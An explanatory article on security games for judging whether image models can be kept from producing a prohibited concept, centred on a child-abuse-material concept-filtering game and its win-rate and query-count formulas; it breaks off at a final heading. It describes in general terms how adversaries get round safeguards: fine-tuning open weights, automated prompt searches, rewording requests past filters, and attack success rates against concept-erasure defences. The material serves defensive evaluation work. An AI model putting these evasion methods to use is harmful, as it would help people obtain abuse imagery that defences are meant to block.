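# Security games for testing whether a generative model can be kept from producing a prohibited concept

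## What a security game is

A security game is a precisely specified experiment in which an adversary tries to make a system fail, with a rule for deciding when the adversary has won. How often the adversary wins measures how secure the system is. Cryptographers devised such games to define what it means for a cipher to be safe, and researchers later adapted them to machine learning. They have recently been applied to generative models, programs that learn from large collections of text or images and then produce new ones. A developer who has promised that an image model will not produce a certain kind of picture, or a regulator checking that promise, wants to know whether anyone can make the model produce it. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) defines a security game for one of the gravest versions of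 this question, in which the prohibited pictures are sexual abuse material depicting children.

Finding no forbidden images after running a fixed list of test prompts is weak evidence that a model can't produce them. Image models involve chance, so the same prompt gives different pictures on different runs. If every run has a 1% chance of producing a forbidden image, an evaluator who tries 50 prompts once each will see no failure about 60% of the time, while an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one. The attacker can also use prompts that aren't on the list and, on some models, change the model itself before entering a prompt. A longer list doesn't solve the problem. As Creţu and colleagues point out, showing that no input produces a forbidden image would require testing every possible prompt with every possible random input, which is infeasible, and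 the theory of these models is not mature enough to supply a proof instead. A security game therefore measures something narrower, the probability that a particular adversary with specified powers succeeds.

### Text-to-image models and their defences

A text-to-image model M takes two inputs, a prompt p and initial noise z, and produces an image x = M(p, z). The prompt is a description in ordinary language. The noise is a long list of random numbers that the software usually draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The same prompt with new noise gives a different image. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, a popular family of these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, a denoising network uses those numbers to turn the noise into a compressed image, and a decoder expands the result into the full image. Generating an image takes seconds on a graphics processor.

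The model learns from captioned images and can combine concepts it learned from separate ones. This ability makes the model useful, but it also makes a prohibition hard to enforce. If X is a combination of concepts, deleting every picture of X from the training data may not stop the model from producing it.

An attacker's options depend on whether the developer releases the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training. People can use a closed-weight model only through a service, where they type prompts and the provider's software normally draws the noise. Anyone can download an open-weight model, choose the noise and alter the parameters. A popular way to alter them is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on a chosen set of images. Creţu and colleagues say this takes less than an hour on a small graphics processor if the attacker uses an efficient method. Some providers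 blur the distinction between closed and open by selling fine-tuning of their closed models, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o.

Developers can intervene before training, after it, or around the finished model. In concept filtering, the developer removes images that show chosen concepts before training and trains on the rest. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x left out images that an automatic score rated as probably unsafe, but other researchers later showed that the models still generated sexually explicit pictures. Nichol and colleagues filtered more drastically, removing all pictures of people, and afterwards could not prompt their model to show any people, harmful or harmless. Such a model is far less general than any commercial or open one, so a developer with a narrower aim has to ask how little they can remove and still block the concept.

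Concept erasure aims to stop an existing model from producing undesired concepts (*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). The developer edits the model's weights or steers it during generation. The results have been fragile. Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* that attackers can recover erased concepts, and they describe a family of methods developed in response, which repeatedly search the model for whatever remains of the concept and erase it.

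A filter on prompts or outputs is a separate program that refuses suspicious requests or blocks finished pictures, leaving the model itself unchanged. This suits a service, where every request passes through the provider's machines, but a person who runs a downloaded model can leave the filter out. Attackers can evade a service's filters too. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models, observes that attackers get past external filters by rewording their requests.

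### The encryption game

Shoup's tutorial on security proofs, *Sequences of Games* (2004), gives the standard example of a cryptographic game. It uses public-key encryption, where anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. The adversary plays against a challenger, who runs the system honestly.

1. The challenger generates the two keys and gives the public one to the adversary.
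2. The adversary chooses two messages and sends both to the challenger.
3. The challenger tosses a fair coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it, and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was, and wins if the guess is right.

The game deliberately gives the attacker an advantage by letting them choose the messages. If they still cannot tell apart the encryptions of two messages they chose, they have little hope of learning anything useful from the encryption of a message they do not know.

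Anyone can win this game half the time by tossing a coin, so Shoup defines the adversary's advantage as the distance between its win probability and one half: |Pr[win] − 1/2|. If a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext, the adversary can encrypt both candidates with the public key, compare the results with the challenger's ciphertext, and win every time, for an advantage of 0.5. A subtler flaw might give the message away in one ciphertext out of ten and reveal nothing in the other nine. The adversary then wins with probability 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, an advantage of 0.05. The formula uses the absolute value because an adversary who is wrong 55% of the time could be right 55% of the time by reversing every answer.

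A scheme is secure in this sense if every efficient adversary has a negligible advantage. Both "efficient" and "negligible" are defined in terms of a security parameter n, which can be thought of as the key length and which the designer can increase. An adversary is efficient if its running time stays below some polynomial in n. An advantage is negligible if it falls below the inverse of every polynomial in n once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible. It is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹ at n = 128, and it halves each time n increases by one. An advantage of 1/n² is not negligible, since it is about one in 16,000 at n = 128 and doubling n only divides it by four.

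The claim covers every efficient adversary, including those nobody has thought of, so testing cannot establish it. Cryptographers instead prove it under an assumption. In ElGamal encryption, a classic public-key scheme, a number computed from the keys masks the message. Shoup starts with the game above and replaces only that number with a random one. The ciphertext is then independent of the coin, so every adversary wins with probability exactly 1/2. An adversary who does better in the original game therefore wins less often when the number is random. Shoup uses this difference to build a program that distinguishes the two kinds of number, which cryptographers assume is infeasible (the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption). The program's advantage at this task equals the adversary's advantage in the encryption game, so if the assumption holds, the adversary's advantage is negligible.

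Nobody knows of a comparable hard problem on which to base the safety of an image model. Creţu and colleagues still call a model insecure if the adversary wins with non-negligible probability. But a trained model is a single object with no security parameter to increase, so the strict definition of "negligible" cannot apply to it. Somebody has to choose a threshold instead, and a measured win probability applies only to the adversary that was tested.

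### Guessing a hidden bit and producing a forbidden object

The encryption game ends in a guess between two equally likely answers, so the adversary's probability of winning is compared with 1/2. Other games in cryptography end differently and can have other reference values. According to Shoup, if a system is secure, the win probability should be close to a particular value, typically 0, 1/2, or the probability of some event in another game that the same adversary plays against a different challenger.

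In a forgery game, for example, the target is 0. A message authentication code is a short tag, computed with a secret key, that lets the receiver check that a message is genuine. The adversary may collect valid tags for messages of their choice and wins by producing a valid tag for a new message. A blind guess at a 128-bit tag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of being right, so 0 is a sensible target.

Producing a prohibited image resembles forgery in that the adversary must produce something, but random guessing gives no baseline for judging the adversary's win rate. A person or a classifier, rather than a mathematical check, decides whether an image wins, and may be wrong. A model may also produce the concept by combining others, even if its training data contained no example of it. In a bit-guessing game, an adversary who won on 3% of queries would have defeated the defence, because reversing every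 answer would make the adversary right 97% of the time. In the image game, the meaning of a 3% win rate depends on the comparison. If the same adversary wins on 60% of queries against an unprotected model, the defence has cut the rate by a factor of twenty. If the adversary wins on 2.5% against a model whose training data never contained the concept, removing training images more strictly would reduce the rate little further. The evaluator has to choose a baseline and justify it, as in games about copyright and about making models unlearn data.

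### How games entered machine learning

Security games entered machine learning through a different concern, that a trained model leaks information about its training data. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", a survey that organises a field's definitions), trace the practice to 2016 work by Wu and colleagues on attribute inference, which means recovering unknown details about a person in the training data.

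Their running example is membership inference, in which the adversary tries to learn whether a particular record was in the training set. If a hospital trained a model on patients with some infectious disease, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. The challenger draws a training set, then tosses a coin to decide whether to pick a record from that set or from the wider population. The challenger trains the model and gives it to the adversary along with the record, and the adversary guesses which of the two the record came from. This is the encryption game with a model in place of a ciphertext. Salem and colleagues measure advantage on a different scale, (Pr[win] − G) / (1 − G), where G is the baseline success rate, so 0 means no gain over the baseline and 1 means a perfect attack. With G = 1/2, an adversary who is right 55% of the time has an advantage of 0.10, twice Shoup's figure.

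By 2022 researchers had published many versions of nominally the same game, and Salem and colleagues found that differences in their details could substantially change the results. One such detail is who picks the record. A random choice measures the average person's risk, while letting the adversary choose measures the worst case, because the adversary will pick an outlier, whose presence in the training data is easier to detect. Another is how much access the adversary has to the model. In a black-box game the adversary can only submit queries, perhaps up to a fixed number, while in a white-box game the adversary can inspect the weights.

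Salem and colleagues also explain why a raw success rate misleads. If an attribute can take only one value, any adversary infers it correctly 100% of the time without learning anything from the model. The success rate should instead be compared with how well the adversary could have guessed from prior knowledge alone, but this baseline is often hard to estimate because nobody can model exactly what an attacker already knows. Designers of privacy games often avoid the difficulty by making the adversary choose between two equally likely values, which sets the baseline at one half. An evaluator of prohibited images cannot do this, because the harm lies in the image rather than in a correct guess. Averages can also mislead, since a privacy attack can do no better than chance across a whole population and still work well against particular people. Similarly, a low win rate over many prompts could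 hide a few that succeed almost every time.

### Security games and game theory

In a security game, the evaluator lets an adversary attack a finished system and counts the adversary's wins. Some work on AI safety instead uses "game" in the game theory sense, where each player has payoffs and the theorist looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. A security game needs neither payoffs nor an equilibrium.

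Wen and colleagues work with the game-theoretic kind. They take turns training two language models against each other, an attacker that rewrites harmful requests and a defender that learns to refuse them. They prove that if every prompt has some safe reply, then at an exact equilibrium of their game the defender gives only safe replies to any prompt, with "safe" defined by the defender's reward. But they concede that computing the exact equilibrium is generally intractable for large language models, and their training only approximates it. The training helped, but when they tested one finished defender with attack methods from outside the training, the methods succeeded on between about a tenth and more than half of the harmful requests. In conversations of several turns, with ten strategies to try for each request, the attacker succeeded more than four times in five.

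*TEA* (2026) gives an example for images. It erases a concept by training the text encoder against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the encoder's output for prompts about the concept from its output for reference prompts. At the equilibrium, the two kinds of output have the same distribution, so the discriminator can do no better than output one half every time. The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity. Even on that assumption, it covers only a discriminator that distinguishes representations, whereas a real attacker wants a picture and may look for prompts unlike any used in training. Neither equilibrium covers a person who downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, because the attacking side in both schemes does not change the defender's weights.

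## Writing the game for a prohibited concept

Creţu and colleagues write their game as G(A, M, L, l̄). A is the adversary and M is the image model under test. L is a labelling function that takes a finished image and returns a label for each property the adversary cares about, and l̄ is the list of labels the adversary wants. The developer is nominally the other player, but applies any protections to the model before the game begins and makes no move during it. The developer also has no secret key or result of a coin toss for the adversary to guess.

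The adversary, written A(T, P, Z), chooses an adaptation algorithm T, a probability distribution P over prompts, and a probability distribution Z over initial noise. The adaptation algorithm, such as fine-tuning, takes the model, a dataset D and a random seed s and returns an altered model M′. The pair (P, Z) is the prompting strategy. One play of the game has four steps.

1. The adversary adapts the model: M′ = T(M).
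2. The adversary draws a prompt and noise, (p, z), from the prompting strategy.
3. The adapted model generates an image, x = M′(p, z).
4. The evaluator labels the image. The adversary wins if L(x) = l̄.

Suppose a developer has promised that a model will not produce an image of a cat wearing a hat. L returns "yes" for an image that shows one and "no" for any other, and the adversary wins when L returns "yes". This adversary does not modify the model. It has two prompts and tosses a fair coin before each query to choose between them. If the better prompt produces a cat in a hat on half its runs and the worse one on a tenth, the win rate is r = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Someone who always used the better prompt would count as a different adversary, with r = 0.50.

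An adversary may want more than the concept alone, such as a photograph rather than a drawing. L then returns two labels and both must match, which can lower a given adversary's win rate but never raise it. Creţu and colleagues extend L in this way to cover image quality, style, apparent age and likeness to a particular person. Their main purpose needs only one label, so L returns "CSAM" if the image shows sexually explicit conduct involving a minor and "Not CSAM" otherwise.

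*TEA* uses similar definitions for concept erasure: a function that returns 1 if an output shows the concept and 0 if not, and a "concept risk" that depends on the model and the distribution of inputs. The erased model must have a low risk on inputs that express the concept. Creţu and colleagues let the adversary choose the distribution and alter the model first, so a model can have a low risk on ordinary requests for the concept and still lose the game.

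### Closed models, open models and fine-tuning services

The definition includes direct misuse as the special case in which T is the identity function, which returns M unchanged whatever the dataset and seed. The adversary's access to the model determines which other functions they can choose for T.

| What the adversary has | Adaptation (T) | Prompts (P) | Noise (Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed-weight model | None | Any | The service's default, typically Gaussian |
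| A closed-weight model with fine-tuning for sale | Any method the provider offers, on data of the adversary's choice | Any | The service's default |
| An open-weight model | Any, or none | Any | Any |

An adversary can do everything in one row that they can do in the rows above it, so releasing the weights can raise the best available win rate but cannot lower it. When a provider starts selling fine-tuning, the model moves down a row even though its parameters haven't changed, and an evaluation that covered only prompting no longer covers everything customers can do.

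T can also be personalisation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to depict a particular subject in new settings. Personalisation once took some technical skill, but Creţu and colleagues point to web services that now do it in one click. The adversary therefore needs access to an algorithm but no expertise.

### Defining a concept and filtering it out

Creţu and colleagues specify what a developer removes from the training data by defining a concept c as a yes/no property P_c and a labelling function L_c. The function returns True if an image depicts an object with that property and False if it doesn't. The concept "child" has the property "is a person less than 18 years old", and "wearing glasses" has the property of having glasses on the face. The researchers count drawings, sculptures and partial views of a body as depictions of a child, because a model could also learn what children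 look like from these.

Let D be a training dataset of image–caption pairs (x, t), and let C′ be the set of concepts the developer decides to filter. The images to remove are those that show at least one of these concepts:

D_C′ = {(x, t) in D : L_c(x) = True for some c in C′}

The filtered dataset is what remains, D \ D_C′.

Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures, of which 30 show a cat and 20 show a hat. Five pictures show both, and in each of them the cat is wearing the hat. Filtering out "cat wearing a hat" removes those 5 and leaves 25 pictures with cats and 15 with hats. Filtering out "cat" removes 30 pictures and filtering out "hat" removes 20, including the 5 prohibited ones in each case. Filtering out every picture with either one removes 45. Broader filtering leaves the model less material for producing the prohibited picture, but also removes more harmless pictures.

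The set operation describes a perfect filter. With billions of images to check, a developer will usually replace L_c with an automated detector, and whatever the detector misses stays in the dataset. Developers also commonly reuse the text encoder and decoder from earlier projects and train only the denoising network from scratch, so the reused parts may have learned from images or captions that did not pass through the filter. Creţu and colleagues therefore describe a filtering defence by four choices: which concepts to filter, how to define them, how to detect them, and which parts of the model to train on the filtered data.

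None of these choices makes the defence succeed by definition. A filter succeeds if adversaries find it very hard, ideally impossible, to win the game against the model trained on the filtered data, and a perfectly clean dataset is only a means to that end.

### Prohibited concepts made from permitted ones

The filtered concepts can differ from the unwanted concept. United States law defines child sexual abuse material as any visual depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Creţu and colleagues split this definition into two concepts, "person under 18 years of age" and "sexually explicit conduct". Since a model may combine concepts it learned separately, the filter has to remove at least one of the two. Removing either also removes any abuse material in the dataset, since every such image shows both. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out images of children because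 "sexually explicit conduct" is broader and harder to define, which makes it harder to detect.

The choice also matched an already popular proposal. Child-safety organisations, including Thorn and All Tech Is Human, recommend removing children from datasets that include adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Creţu told Koltermann (2026), in *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, that there was little evidence on whether such filtering worked.

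Researchers call the underlying ability compositional generalisation. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) says a model has this ability if its images match the true distribution of images for each description, not only on the concept combinations in its training data but also on a strictly larger set. In the example above, a model trained only on cats on sofas and dogs in hats would go beyond its training set if it correctly drew a cat in a hat.

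It can be hard to show that a combination was missing from the training data. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives the harmless example of a cow jumping over a candlestick. A keyword search of the training captions found two that mentioned both a cow and a candlestick, but neither described the scene, and one was about a page of heraldic crests. A keyword search can also miss combinations, since captions leave out much of what a picture shows.

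Dataset size is a poor guide to how well a model will combine concepts. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers trained models on some combinations of a set of visual skills and tested them on the rest. For the same number of training images, models did better on unseen combinations when they had seen more combinations than when they had seen fewer combinations more often. If this carries over from controlled experiments to images collected from the web, a developer who deletes every example of one pairing but keeps many others is still teaching the model to combine concepts. That is an inference, but it is a reason to measure what the filtered model can produce instead of counting deleted images.

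### Why the ideal requirement fails

Ideally, a model would count as secure only if no adversary could win, whatever their adaptation algorithm and prompting strategy. Creţu and colleagues drop this requirement because it cannot be proved with current theory, and testing cannot cover every input, let alone every way of adapting the model. With a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten words. At a billion images a second, testing each string with just one noise value would take 10³¹ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

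Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, conclude that an exact upper bound on the failure probability is intractable even for inputs whose numerical encodings lie close to that of a single reference prompt naming the concept. Computing it would require an exhaustive check of a continuous region of encodings and of the noise, along with a perfect judge of whether each image shows the concept.

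Some theorems cover every adversary, but only under strong assumptions. *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) states a bound on the success of any adaptive adversary (one who adjusts their approach as they go) that holds if the model's outputs carry no information about the concept. That condition is close to what an evaluator wants to find out.

For open-weight models, no defence can meet the ideal, because the definition lets an adversary choose a T that ignores M and trains a new model from scratch on prohibited images. This adversary always wins, but we learn nothing about M from its success. A useful requirement must therefore account for how much work the adversary does.

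### From a win rate to a waiting time

Real adversaries can't try everything either, so Creţu and colleagues replace the ideal with a limit on time. They fix one adversary and let r be the probability that a single query wins. (Their printed formula for r contains a misprint; the intended one is r = Pr[L(T(M)(p, z)) = l̄].) A query fails with probability 1 − r. If the queries are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one win is

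1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Let α be the chance of success that the evaluator regards as too high, here 95%. The query count Q is the smallest n for which 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ α, which is ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − r) rounded up to a whole number. When r is small and α is 95%, Q is close to 3/r, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

The adversary also spends time. Let t₁ be the time needed to adapt the model, which is zero for direct misuse, and t₂ the time needed to generate and label one image. The developer chooses a limit t_max, and the model is secure against this adversary if

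t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max.

Suppose that generating an image and looking at it takes 10 seconds in all, and that the adversary uses the model as it is.

| Win rate r | Query count Q | Time at 10 seconds an image |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 90 seconds |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 11 months |
| 5 in 100 million | About 60 million | 19 years |

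Creţu and colleagues mention 20 years as an example of a long limit. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds, enough for 63 million images at this speed, so r has to be below 3 divided by 63 million, or just under 5 in 100 million. A failure rate of one in a million is about twenty times too high.

A model that meets the 20-year limit only keeps the adversary's chance of success below 95% over those 20 years. At the win rate that just satisfies the limit, the adversary has a 5% chance of winning within about four months and an even chance within about four years and eight months. An evaluator who wants success within 20 years to be unlikely should choose a small α. With α = 5%, the same limit requires a win rate nearly 60 times lower.

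The inequality implies a different goal for each kind of release. Creţu and colleagues say the developer of an open-weight model should aim to make adaptation itself take about as long as t_max, so that an attacker would need about as much effort as training a model from scratch. The developer of a closed-weight model should aim to make Q very large. Fine-tuning is currently so quick that t₁ adds little, so the researchers use Q alone to measure difficulty in their experiments.

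### What the definition leaves out

The inequality measures the time to the first winning image. Suppose an adversary could raise the win rate from 1% to 30% by spending an hour fine-tuning a model. They would need 50 minutes to reach a 95% chance of success without fine-tuning and just over an hour with it, so by this measure adapting the model is slightly slower. But 100 images would take about 28 hours on average without fine-tuning and less than 2 with it, because the model needs to be fine-tuned only once. The same is true when several people share the adapted model.

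The formula for Q also assumes that r is the same for every query, which can be false when adaptation involves chance. If half of all fine-tuning runs produce a model that wins on 60% of queries and the other half produce one that never wins, the average r is 30%, which gives Q = 9. But an adversary who fine-tunes only once has a 50% chance of getting a model that never wins, so their chance of winning can't exceed one half however many queries they make. An evaluator therefore has to measure r separately for each adapted model and count t₁ again whenever the adversary starts over.

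The adversary in the game also learns nothing from one query to the next, since every prompt comes from the same fixed distribution. A person in the cat example would soon notice that one of the two prompts works better and stop using the other, which cuts Q from 9 to 5. The definition can represent this person after the switch, as a new adversary with r = 0.50, but it can't represent the trials that led to the switch. The provider in the game can't respond to earlier queries either. A real service could suspend an account after a run of suspicious requests, long before the adversary reaches Q queries, although Creţu and colleagues note that attackers can open several accounts.

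The most serious gap comes from judging one given adversary at a time. Cryptographers know a version of this problem from hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a string of fixed length. There are more inputs than strings, so some inputs must give the same string, and a hash function is supposed to make these collisions hard to find. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that an efficient program for finding a collision always exists, because it only has to contain a colliding pair and print it, though people may be unable to write the program down. According to the blog post *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling the widely used hash function SHA-512 collision resistant means claiming that no human knows such a program, as far as anyone can tell.

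The same reasoning applies to any open-weight model with even one winning input. An adversary who submits that prompt and noise has r = 1 and Q = 1, and finishes in 10 seconds. Requiring the inequality to hold for every adversary that exists mathematically would therefore bring back the ideal requirement that nobody can ever win. The inequality makes sense only for adversaries somebody has found, so the work of finding them is a large part of what protects the model.

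Cryptographers often give the hash function a randomly drawn key so that a collision memorised beforehand is of little use. In the game in Mihir Bellare's lecture slides, the adversary receives the key, which is not secret, and has to find a collision for that key. An evaluator of a released image model has nothing comparable to redraw. Everyone who downloads the model has the same weights, so an input that one person discovers works for everyone they pass it to.

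In Creţu and colleagues' own experiments, Q leaves out most of the images that one adversary generates. This adversary uses an automated search to improve a prompt. Each search generated about 200 images and returned one, which an automated detector had already judged to show the stand-in concept. The researchers then calculated r from human ratings of the returned images alone. For one of their filtered models this gave Q = 9, compared with Q = 12 for an adversary who drew prompts from a fixed list. But nine searches generate about 1,800 images, which takes five hours at 10 seconds an image, while the adversary with the list generates 12 images in two minutes. An attacker could generate fewer than 1,800 by stopping each search at the first satisfactory picture. They could also reuse a good prompt with new noise, but Q as calculated here doesn't show how often that would work.

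An evaluator can correct the total time by adding a search time t₀, which makes the requirement t₀ + t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max. Someone who receives a ready-made prompt has a t₀ of zero, so it's useful to report the total both with and without t₀.

Leaving out the search makes an adversary look faster than they were. Searching too little causes the opposite error, because the resulting r is too low for a more patient attacker. Mansi and colleagues measured how large this error can be by running automated prompt searches of increasing length against three versions of an image model, each with sexual content erased by a different method. They recorded the attack success rate, which is the share of a finite set of adversarial prompts that still elicit the concept. With 100 queries, the rate was 0% for all three versions. With 10,000, it was 8%, 60% and 65%, and it was still rising when the researchers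 stopped.

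## Choosing the baseline and the usefulness condition

*BARRIER* (2026), a paper on concept erasure, reports that Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity for 74.73% of a set of test prompts, and that an erasure method called UCE lowered this to 20%. Whether 20% is a pass depends on the baseline. The evaluator can compare the win rate with a fixed limit near zero, the same model's rate before the defence, the rate for a model that never saw the prohibited material, or the rate at which the concept appears when nobody asks for it. A model can meet any one of these baselines and still produce the concept.

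### A fixed limit

The simplest requirement is that r stays below a small number r_max for every adversary tested. Creţu and colleagues' time limit is a requirement of this kind, since it sets a maximum r when the speed is known. With a fixed limit, the evaluator needs no second model for comparison. A fixed limit also suits prohibitions where the harm lies in the image itself, because that harm doesn't depend on what other models would have produced.

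Research on concept erasure often reports 1 − r instead of r. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) defines the erasure rate as one minus the average score of a concept detector. If the detector's output is only yes or no, this is the share of images in which it doesn't detect the concept. An erasure rate of 99% then means r = 1%, but only for someone who doesn't attack the model, since the definition assumes ordinary prompts.

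A model can meet a strict limit and still produce prohibited images if enough people use it. If r is one in a million and adversaries together submit ten million queries a day, they will get about ten prohibited images a day. A limit chosen for a single attacker may be far too loose for a popular service.

### The same model without the defence

The evaluator runs the same adversary against the model with and without its defence and compares the two win rates. For concept erasure, the unprotected model is the one the developer started from. For concept filtering, the evaluator has to train a second model on the unfiltered data, as Creţu and colleagues did.

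Comparing the defended model with the undefended one measures what the defence contributed. If a weak model produces the concept on only 0.5% of queries without a defence, it already passes a 1% limit, and a developer who adds a useless filter could take credit for the result. The comparison would show that the filter made no difference.

A large improvement can still leave the concept easy to obtain. An attacker who draws prompts at random from the set in *BARRIER* needs Q = 3 queries against the unprotected model and Q = 14 against the one edited with UCE. At 10 seconds an image, the 11 extra queries take about two minutes.

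The size of the improvement also depends on the adversary. *BARRIER* reports these success rates for ordinary prompts and for a published attack called CCE:

| Model | Ordinary prompts | CCE attack |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 74.73% | 94.73% |
| Edited with UCE | 20.00% | 70.52% |
| Edited with ESD | 3.15% | 86.31% |
| Edited with STEREO | 1.05% | 4.21% |

On ordinary prompts, ESD cut the rate by a factor of 24 and did much better than UCE, but under the CCE attack it cut the rate by less than a tenth and did worse than UCE. So a claim that a defence makes a concept 24 times harder to produce means little unless it specifies the adversary.

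### A model that never saw the material

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model. Deleting the examples and retraining from scratch does this but usually takes too much compute, so researchers look for methods that need less and compare the results with a retrained model. *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation* (Tu, Hu and Ma, 2024) turns this comparison into a security game.

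1. The evaluator splits a dataset at random into a retain set, a forget set and a test set, with the forget and test sets equal in size.
2. The challenger trains a model on the retain and forget sets together, then applies the unlearning method to remove the forget set.
3. A secret bit determines whether the adversary will receive examples from the forget set or from the test set.
4. The adversary inspects the unlearned model and the examples, and guesses which set they came from.

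The adversary's advantage is the difference between how often they answer "test" for examples from the test set and for examples from the forget set, averaged over all possible splits. An adversary who answers "test" 70% of the time in the first case and 45% in the second has an advantage of 0.25.

Tu and colleagues prove that every adversary has an advantage of exactly zero against retraining from scratch. A retrained model has seen neither the forget set nor the test set. Each split has a mirror image in which these two sets swap places, and retraining treats both the same because it uses only the retain set. An adversary who always answers "test" for blurry pictures may do well on one split, but loses as much on its mirror image. Earlier evaluations that used a single split and the attacker's raw accuracy lacked this property, and could rank retraining below a method that only approximates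 it.

An unlearning method's score is one minus the largest advantage that any efficient adversary can achieve, and testing a few adversaries can't establish that maximum. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that, in a similar game, several unlearning methods looked much safer against attackers who applied one rule to every example than against attackers who built a separate rule for each example.

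A model that passes such a game reveals no more about the deleted examples than a model that was never trained on them, but it may still produce similar images. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that may still produce images resembling Spiderman after its developer removes every copyrighted picture of him from the training data.

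Whether a model passes can depend on the baseline. Suppose a developer deletes every picture of a cat wearing a hat, keeps the other pictures of cats and hats, and trains a model from scratch. The model combines what it learned and draws a cat in a hat on 40% of requests. It passes if the baseline is a model that never saw the prohibited pictures, since it is such a model itself, but it exceeds a fixed limit of 1% by a factor of 40. An attacker needs only six queries for a 95% chance of getting at least one prohibited picture.

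Any perfect concept filter passes this comparison automatically, so evaluators can't use it to tell whether the filter prevents anything. The result changes if the reference model's training data contained no cats. If that model produces a cat in a hat on 0.2% of requests, the developer's model does so 200 times as often. An evaluator who uses this baseline therefore has to specify whether the reference model's training data lacked only the prohibited combination or also one of its parts.

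An attacker may also use the prompt to restore knowledge that the developer removed. *UnUnlearning* (2024) argues that this can work even after exact unlearning if the model can learn from explanations or examples in its prompt.

### Copyright and the clean room

A model that never saw the material makes the most sense as a baseline in copyright. To prove infringement in the United States, a copyright holder must show that the new work is substantially similar and that the defendant had access to the original, since someone who independently creates a similar work hasn't copied it.

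Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, built a definition called near access-freeness on this idea. For each copyrighted work C, they take a "safe" model trained without access to C. The model under test is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x, every output y and every such work C,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model under test produces y, and safe_C(y | x) is the same probability for the safe model. The bound also holds for any set of outputs, including everything substantially similar to C. If the safe model would reproduce C by accident once in a trillion attempts and k is 3, the tested model does so at most eight times in a trillion.

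If the user pastes the whole text of C into the prompt and asks the model to print it, the safe model will also comply. The model can then reproduce the work every time and still satisfy the definition. Vyas and colleagues think this is reasonable, because nobody would blame a word processor for copyrighted text that the user pasted into it.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2026) proves that near access-freeness can also fail when the user has done nothing of the kind. One of his proofs concerns the main algorithm that Vyas and colleagues proposed, which splits the training data in two and trains a model on each half. It gives every output the smaller of the two models' probabilities, then scales the results up to add to 1. A work that appears in only one half should get a low probability, because the other model is unlikely to produce it.

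Cohen breaks this with a training procedure that stores each work under a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. When a user enters that description, the model trained on the work gives it probability 1 and every other output probability 0. Suppose the other model gives the work a probability of one in a billion. The smaller of the two models' probabilities is then one in a billion for the work and zero for every other output, so rescaling them to sum to 1 makes the work certain to appear. The algorithm's guarantee still holds, but only because it allows k to vary with the prompt. Here k is about 30 bits, and 2³⁰ is roughly a billion, so the bound permits a probability of 1.

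Fixing k at a small value doesn't solve the problem, because the definition limits each query separately. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1 at equal probability, and the tested model gives the correct value of one bit of a copyrighted file 53.6% of the time. The tested model satisfies the definition with k = 0.1. A user who repeats the query 2,000 times and takes the majority answer will get the bit right more than 99.9% of the time, and can then move on to the next bit. Cohen proves that for any k above zero, some models meet the definition but let a user recover the entire training dataset with probability above 0.99.

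Cohen's replacement considers everything a user does, including repeated prompts. It compares the real situation with a "clean room", in which the same user has a model trained on the same data minus one copyrighted work and everything derived from it. A user is β-blameless if, whichever work is removed and whatever else they know, they have at most a β chance in the clean room of copying any work absent from that model's training data. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user has at most a κ chance of copying when using the real model. The person who pastes in a whole text isn't blameless, because they would also copy it in the clean room.

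Cohen shows that differentially private training, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model, satisfies this definition if no copyrighted work contributed to more than one item in the dataset. The price is a very small β. With a privacy parameter ε of 5 and a dataset that gives access to 200,000 copyrighted works, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs β to be about three in a billion. (Cohen's text gives about one in a million, which doesn't follow from his formula.)

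The clean room protects people who are trying not to copy, while a security game for prohibited images concerns people who are trying to obtain them. If a model in the clean room can combine cats and hats, anyone who asks it for a cat in a hat is likely to get one. That person isn't blameless, so the definition does not limit what they can obtain from the real model. Independent creation also does not excuse a prohibited image.

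### Independence between the request and the image

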